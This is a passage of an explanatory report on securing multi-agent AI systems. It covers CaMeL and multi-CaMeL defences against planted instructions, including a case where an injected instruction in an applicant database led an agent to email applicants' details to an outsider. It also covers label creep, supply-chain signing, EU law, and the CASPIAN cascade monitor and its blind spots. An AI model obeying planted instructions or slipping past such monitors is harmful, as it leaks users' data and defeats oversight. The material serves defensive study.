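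A planted passage can still make the summary false, but it can't add a second recipient because the model that chose the recipient never received the passage. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of planted instructions, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks.

CaMeL blocks part of the route by which one component's output becomes another's input, but its protection can fail between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The orchestrator handled the database text as untrusted data, but put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent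 treated the whole message as its user's request, so it obeyed the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two channels. One contains instructions, which the interpreter prevents from depending on any tool's output, and the other contains data that the receiving agent's planner can't read. The researchers split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks for each model and design.

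| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from protecting each agent separately, and multi-CaMeL stopped the last nine or so attacks. Without CaMeL, nearly all the successful attacks were against the two older models. The newer models largely resisted these attacks on their own, but the attacks were not tailored to them, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model.

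The loss of usefulness was larger. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner has to commit to a program before it receives any data. If a search returns figures for the wrong dates, the program may continue without detecting the error.

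Untrusted data can still decide which branch of a program runs, and the interpreter can miss some of these indirect influences. The guarantee covers only agents arranged as a tree, in which each has one superior. CaMeL also trusts whatever program it receives from the privileged model. If the reply passes through a gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway can rewrite the program, and only the interpreter's fixed policies can stop harmful actions.

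### Labels that spread too far

CaMeL's labels come from an older method called information-flow control. *SPA* (2026) describes its two main forms. Confidentiality labels keep secrets from people who aren't allowed to read them, while integrity labels keep untrustworthy data away from important actions. Anything made from labelled data normally inherits the strictest label among its inputs. Over a long task, almost everything may therefore end up labelled secret or untrusted, and the policies then block harmless work.

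*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this effect, called label creep, without using language models. Agents divided tasks of 20 tool calls among themselves, and some of the calls introduced sensitive data. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of calls that ran under a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher in a star arrangement than with the best possible wiring. A full mesh matched the best wiring because data went straight to the agent that needed it, without contaminating other agents on the way.

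Dense links therefore help limit label creep, whereas sparse links are often better for containing a false claim. A mesh also gives the defender more links to watch, with 10 among five agents and 190 among 20. No arrangement eliminated label creep, but giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced it in every arrangement without adding links, which makes this the easier improvement.

Other systems remove labels selectively. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and keeps only their labels. On AgentDojo, it removed more of the unnecessary labels than the alternatives tested and let no attack through. APPA lets an agent inspect untrusted data in a separate run so its main context stays clean. It kept usefulness between 64.2 and 91 percent, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The true attack success rate could still be as high as about 0.2 percent,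 and it could be higher against an attacker who studies the system.

### Signatures, fixed versions and waiting

The measures so far limit what a bad component can do once it is running. Provenance checks, which look at where a component came from and who has changed it, are meant to keep bad components out. To sign a model or package, the maker computes the file's digital fingerprint and uses a private key to create a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

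A valid signature doesn't prove that the training data was clean, that the code is safe or that the right person started the release. A build system usually signs whatever it has just built, so an attacker who controls it can get a valid signature without stealing the key, as happened with the malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026. A signature check would have been more useful in March, when the attackers bypassed the build system and uploaded their files directly.

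A model's signature no longer applies once someone fine-tunes the model or converts it to another format, because either change alters the fingerprint. Each developer and repackager in the chain therefore has to check the version it received and sign its own. The user's code also has to include a check, which Nguyen and colleagues seldom found.

A program can be set to accept only a component with a specific version or fingerprint. This prevents a supplier's new release from taking effect without notice, but old flaws also remain until somebody approves an update.

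Waiting a day before adopting new releases would have kept out the compromised LiteLLM files, because PyPI blocked both sets in less than two hours. The same wait would delay urgent repairs, so operators need an exception for those. Waiting also depends on other people installing the release first or scanning it. A backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears could go unnoticed for longer than any reasonable delay.

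An inventory of components, often called a software bill of materials, shortens the search for bad copies after a compromise, but it doesn't block any of the four routes. For AI systems, it should list models, datasets and embedding models as well as packages, with fingerprints and download dates, so that the firm can tell whether it holds a bad copy.

### What the rules require

European Union law makes some of these measures compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of digital products to keep a machine-readable bill of materials that covers at least the direct dependencies, to take care when they use third-party components, and to distribute updates securely. Under the original timetable, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since September 11, 2026, but most other duties, including the bill of materials, apply only from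 December 11, 2027.

A list of direct dependencies would often miss a package like LiteLLM, which reached some users through other software. The Act applies to products, and covers an online service mainly when the product's maker is responsible for the service and the product needs it to work, so it may not cover a foundation model that a firm only rents.

A different law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers supplier concentration. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their technology contracts and, before signing one that supports a critical function, consider whether they could easily replace the supplier. The law also lets European supervisors oversee suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. It included the cloud businesses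 of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company that mainly develops AI models.

Neither law limits how many firms may depend on one model. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this number is what matters, because in their calculations neither adding agents nor improving monitoring can reduce the risk from a shared model below a certain level. They say their figures are illustrative, so their argument gives more support for measuring the dependence than for setting any particular limit.

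### Watching for a cascade

Some attacks will get past all these barriers, so operators also need to notice damage while it is spreading. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) monitors how agents influence one another. After each turn, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict what another does, beyond what the second agent's own past would predict. It makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tools and executed actions.

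CASPIAN combines the estimates into a matrix and calculates the strength of its two leading patterns of influence. In normal work, one pattern dominates. CASPIAN treats activity as suspicious when total influence grows and the second pattern approaches the first in strength. Before raising an alarm, it checks for a sudden change in this structure or for spread across several channels. It confirms a slower attack only if the signs persist over several turns.

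The tests of CASPIAN covered 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones on four agent toolkits. With the alarm set to go off in 5 percent of harmless runs, CASPIAN caught 79.0 percent of attacks overall, and 74.3 percent within five turns. The overall rate fell to 61.2 percent when it had access only to messages. On the AutoGen toolkit it caught 86.8 percent, against 64.5 percent for the best earlier monitor of agent networks. The results for the LLM Debate toolkit are less certain, because the paper gives detection rates of 72 to 76 percent in one table and 84 percent in another.

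A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is high for everyday use. If one run in 1,000 is under attack, 100,000 runs include 100 attacks. CASPIAN would catch 79 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms, so about one alarm in 64 would be real. An operator could reasonably let such an alarm pause a payment, but not shut down the system each time.

CASPIAN also tries to identify the agent where the trouble began, the one that amplified it and the one that relayed it. It found the origin in 73 to 86 percent of cases, but identified all three correctly in only 33 to 51 percent. Isolating only the suspected origin might not stop the spread. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test attackers who try to avoid detection.

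Some damage is hard to detect from the steps agents take. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes runs in which agents used corrupted information and reached a wrong result through almost the same steps as usual. In other runs, the agents took very different steps and still got the right answer. Inspecting the claims themselves, as Xie, Zhu and colleagues did, can catch some of the errors that leave the steps almost unchanged, provided the system can also block the bad claims it finds.

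A monitor can prevent harm only if it detects the problem in time. Nagaraj and Lee prove that detection can't reduce irreversible harm, but they assume that no review can intercept the irreversible action, and this assumption already contains most of their conclusion. It fits an alarm that sounds after an agent has sent a payment, but a permission check that holds the payment until someone approves it can prevent the loss.

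### The six applications again

Suppose the firm behind the six applications in the original example now makes these changes:

- Each application runs its own copy of the gateway software, with only its own keys, which expire after an hour.
- Two applications adopt a new gateway release after a day, and the other four after a week.
- Two applications read an index of staff policies and three read an index of insurance rules, with separate administrators.
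- Planners never read retrieved text.
- The gateway's developers run their security scanner where it can't change the code or read any passwords.

| What the attacker controls | Reach before | Reach after |
|---|---|---|
| One running gateway | 6 | 1 |
| A new gateway release, or the key that signs it | 6 | 0 on the first day, 2 for the rest of the week, then 6 |
| One index | 5 | 2 or 3 for answers, 0 for choosing actions |
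| Base model | 4 | 4 |
| Security scanner | 6 | 0 |
| Identity system | Not in the example | 6 |
| Monitor that can rewrite messages | Not in the example | 6 |

The first row makes the new design look better than it is. Separate copies, like two gateways that divide the applications between them, make it harder to reach all six applications at once, but they don't lower the average number exposed unless each copy is also harder to break into. A flaw in the gateway's code would still let an attacker break into the copies one after another.

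The scanner's zero depends on how the gateway's developers organize their release process, which the firm can't change. The zero means only that the scanner can't insert anything. A corrupted scanner could still fail to flag malicious code that someone else inserted.

The base model's reach doesn't change, because the four copies already contain any flaw it has. Narrow permissions limit what a flawed copy can do, and pinning the model version keeps out a corrupted later version, but only a different base model would reduce the number of copies affected.

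The identity system is now the most dangerous part. Whoever controls it can issue valid keys for every application, and short lifetimes don't help when the attacker can renew the keys. Still, it is easier to defend than the old gateway because it doesn't need to read prompts, documents or replies. The firm can require two people to approve any change to it, as long as no single account can turn that rule off. The gateway's developers need the same protection for their signing key.

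The monitor has to see everything to be useful, so an intruder who takes it over could read the messages of all six applications. Its designers can choose how much control it has over those messages. If it can pause them but not alter them, the intruder can cause an outage and steal secrets, but can't change an answer or start a payment.
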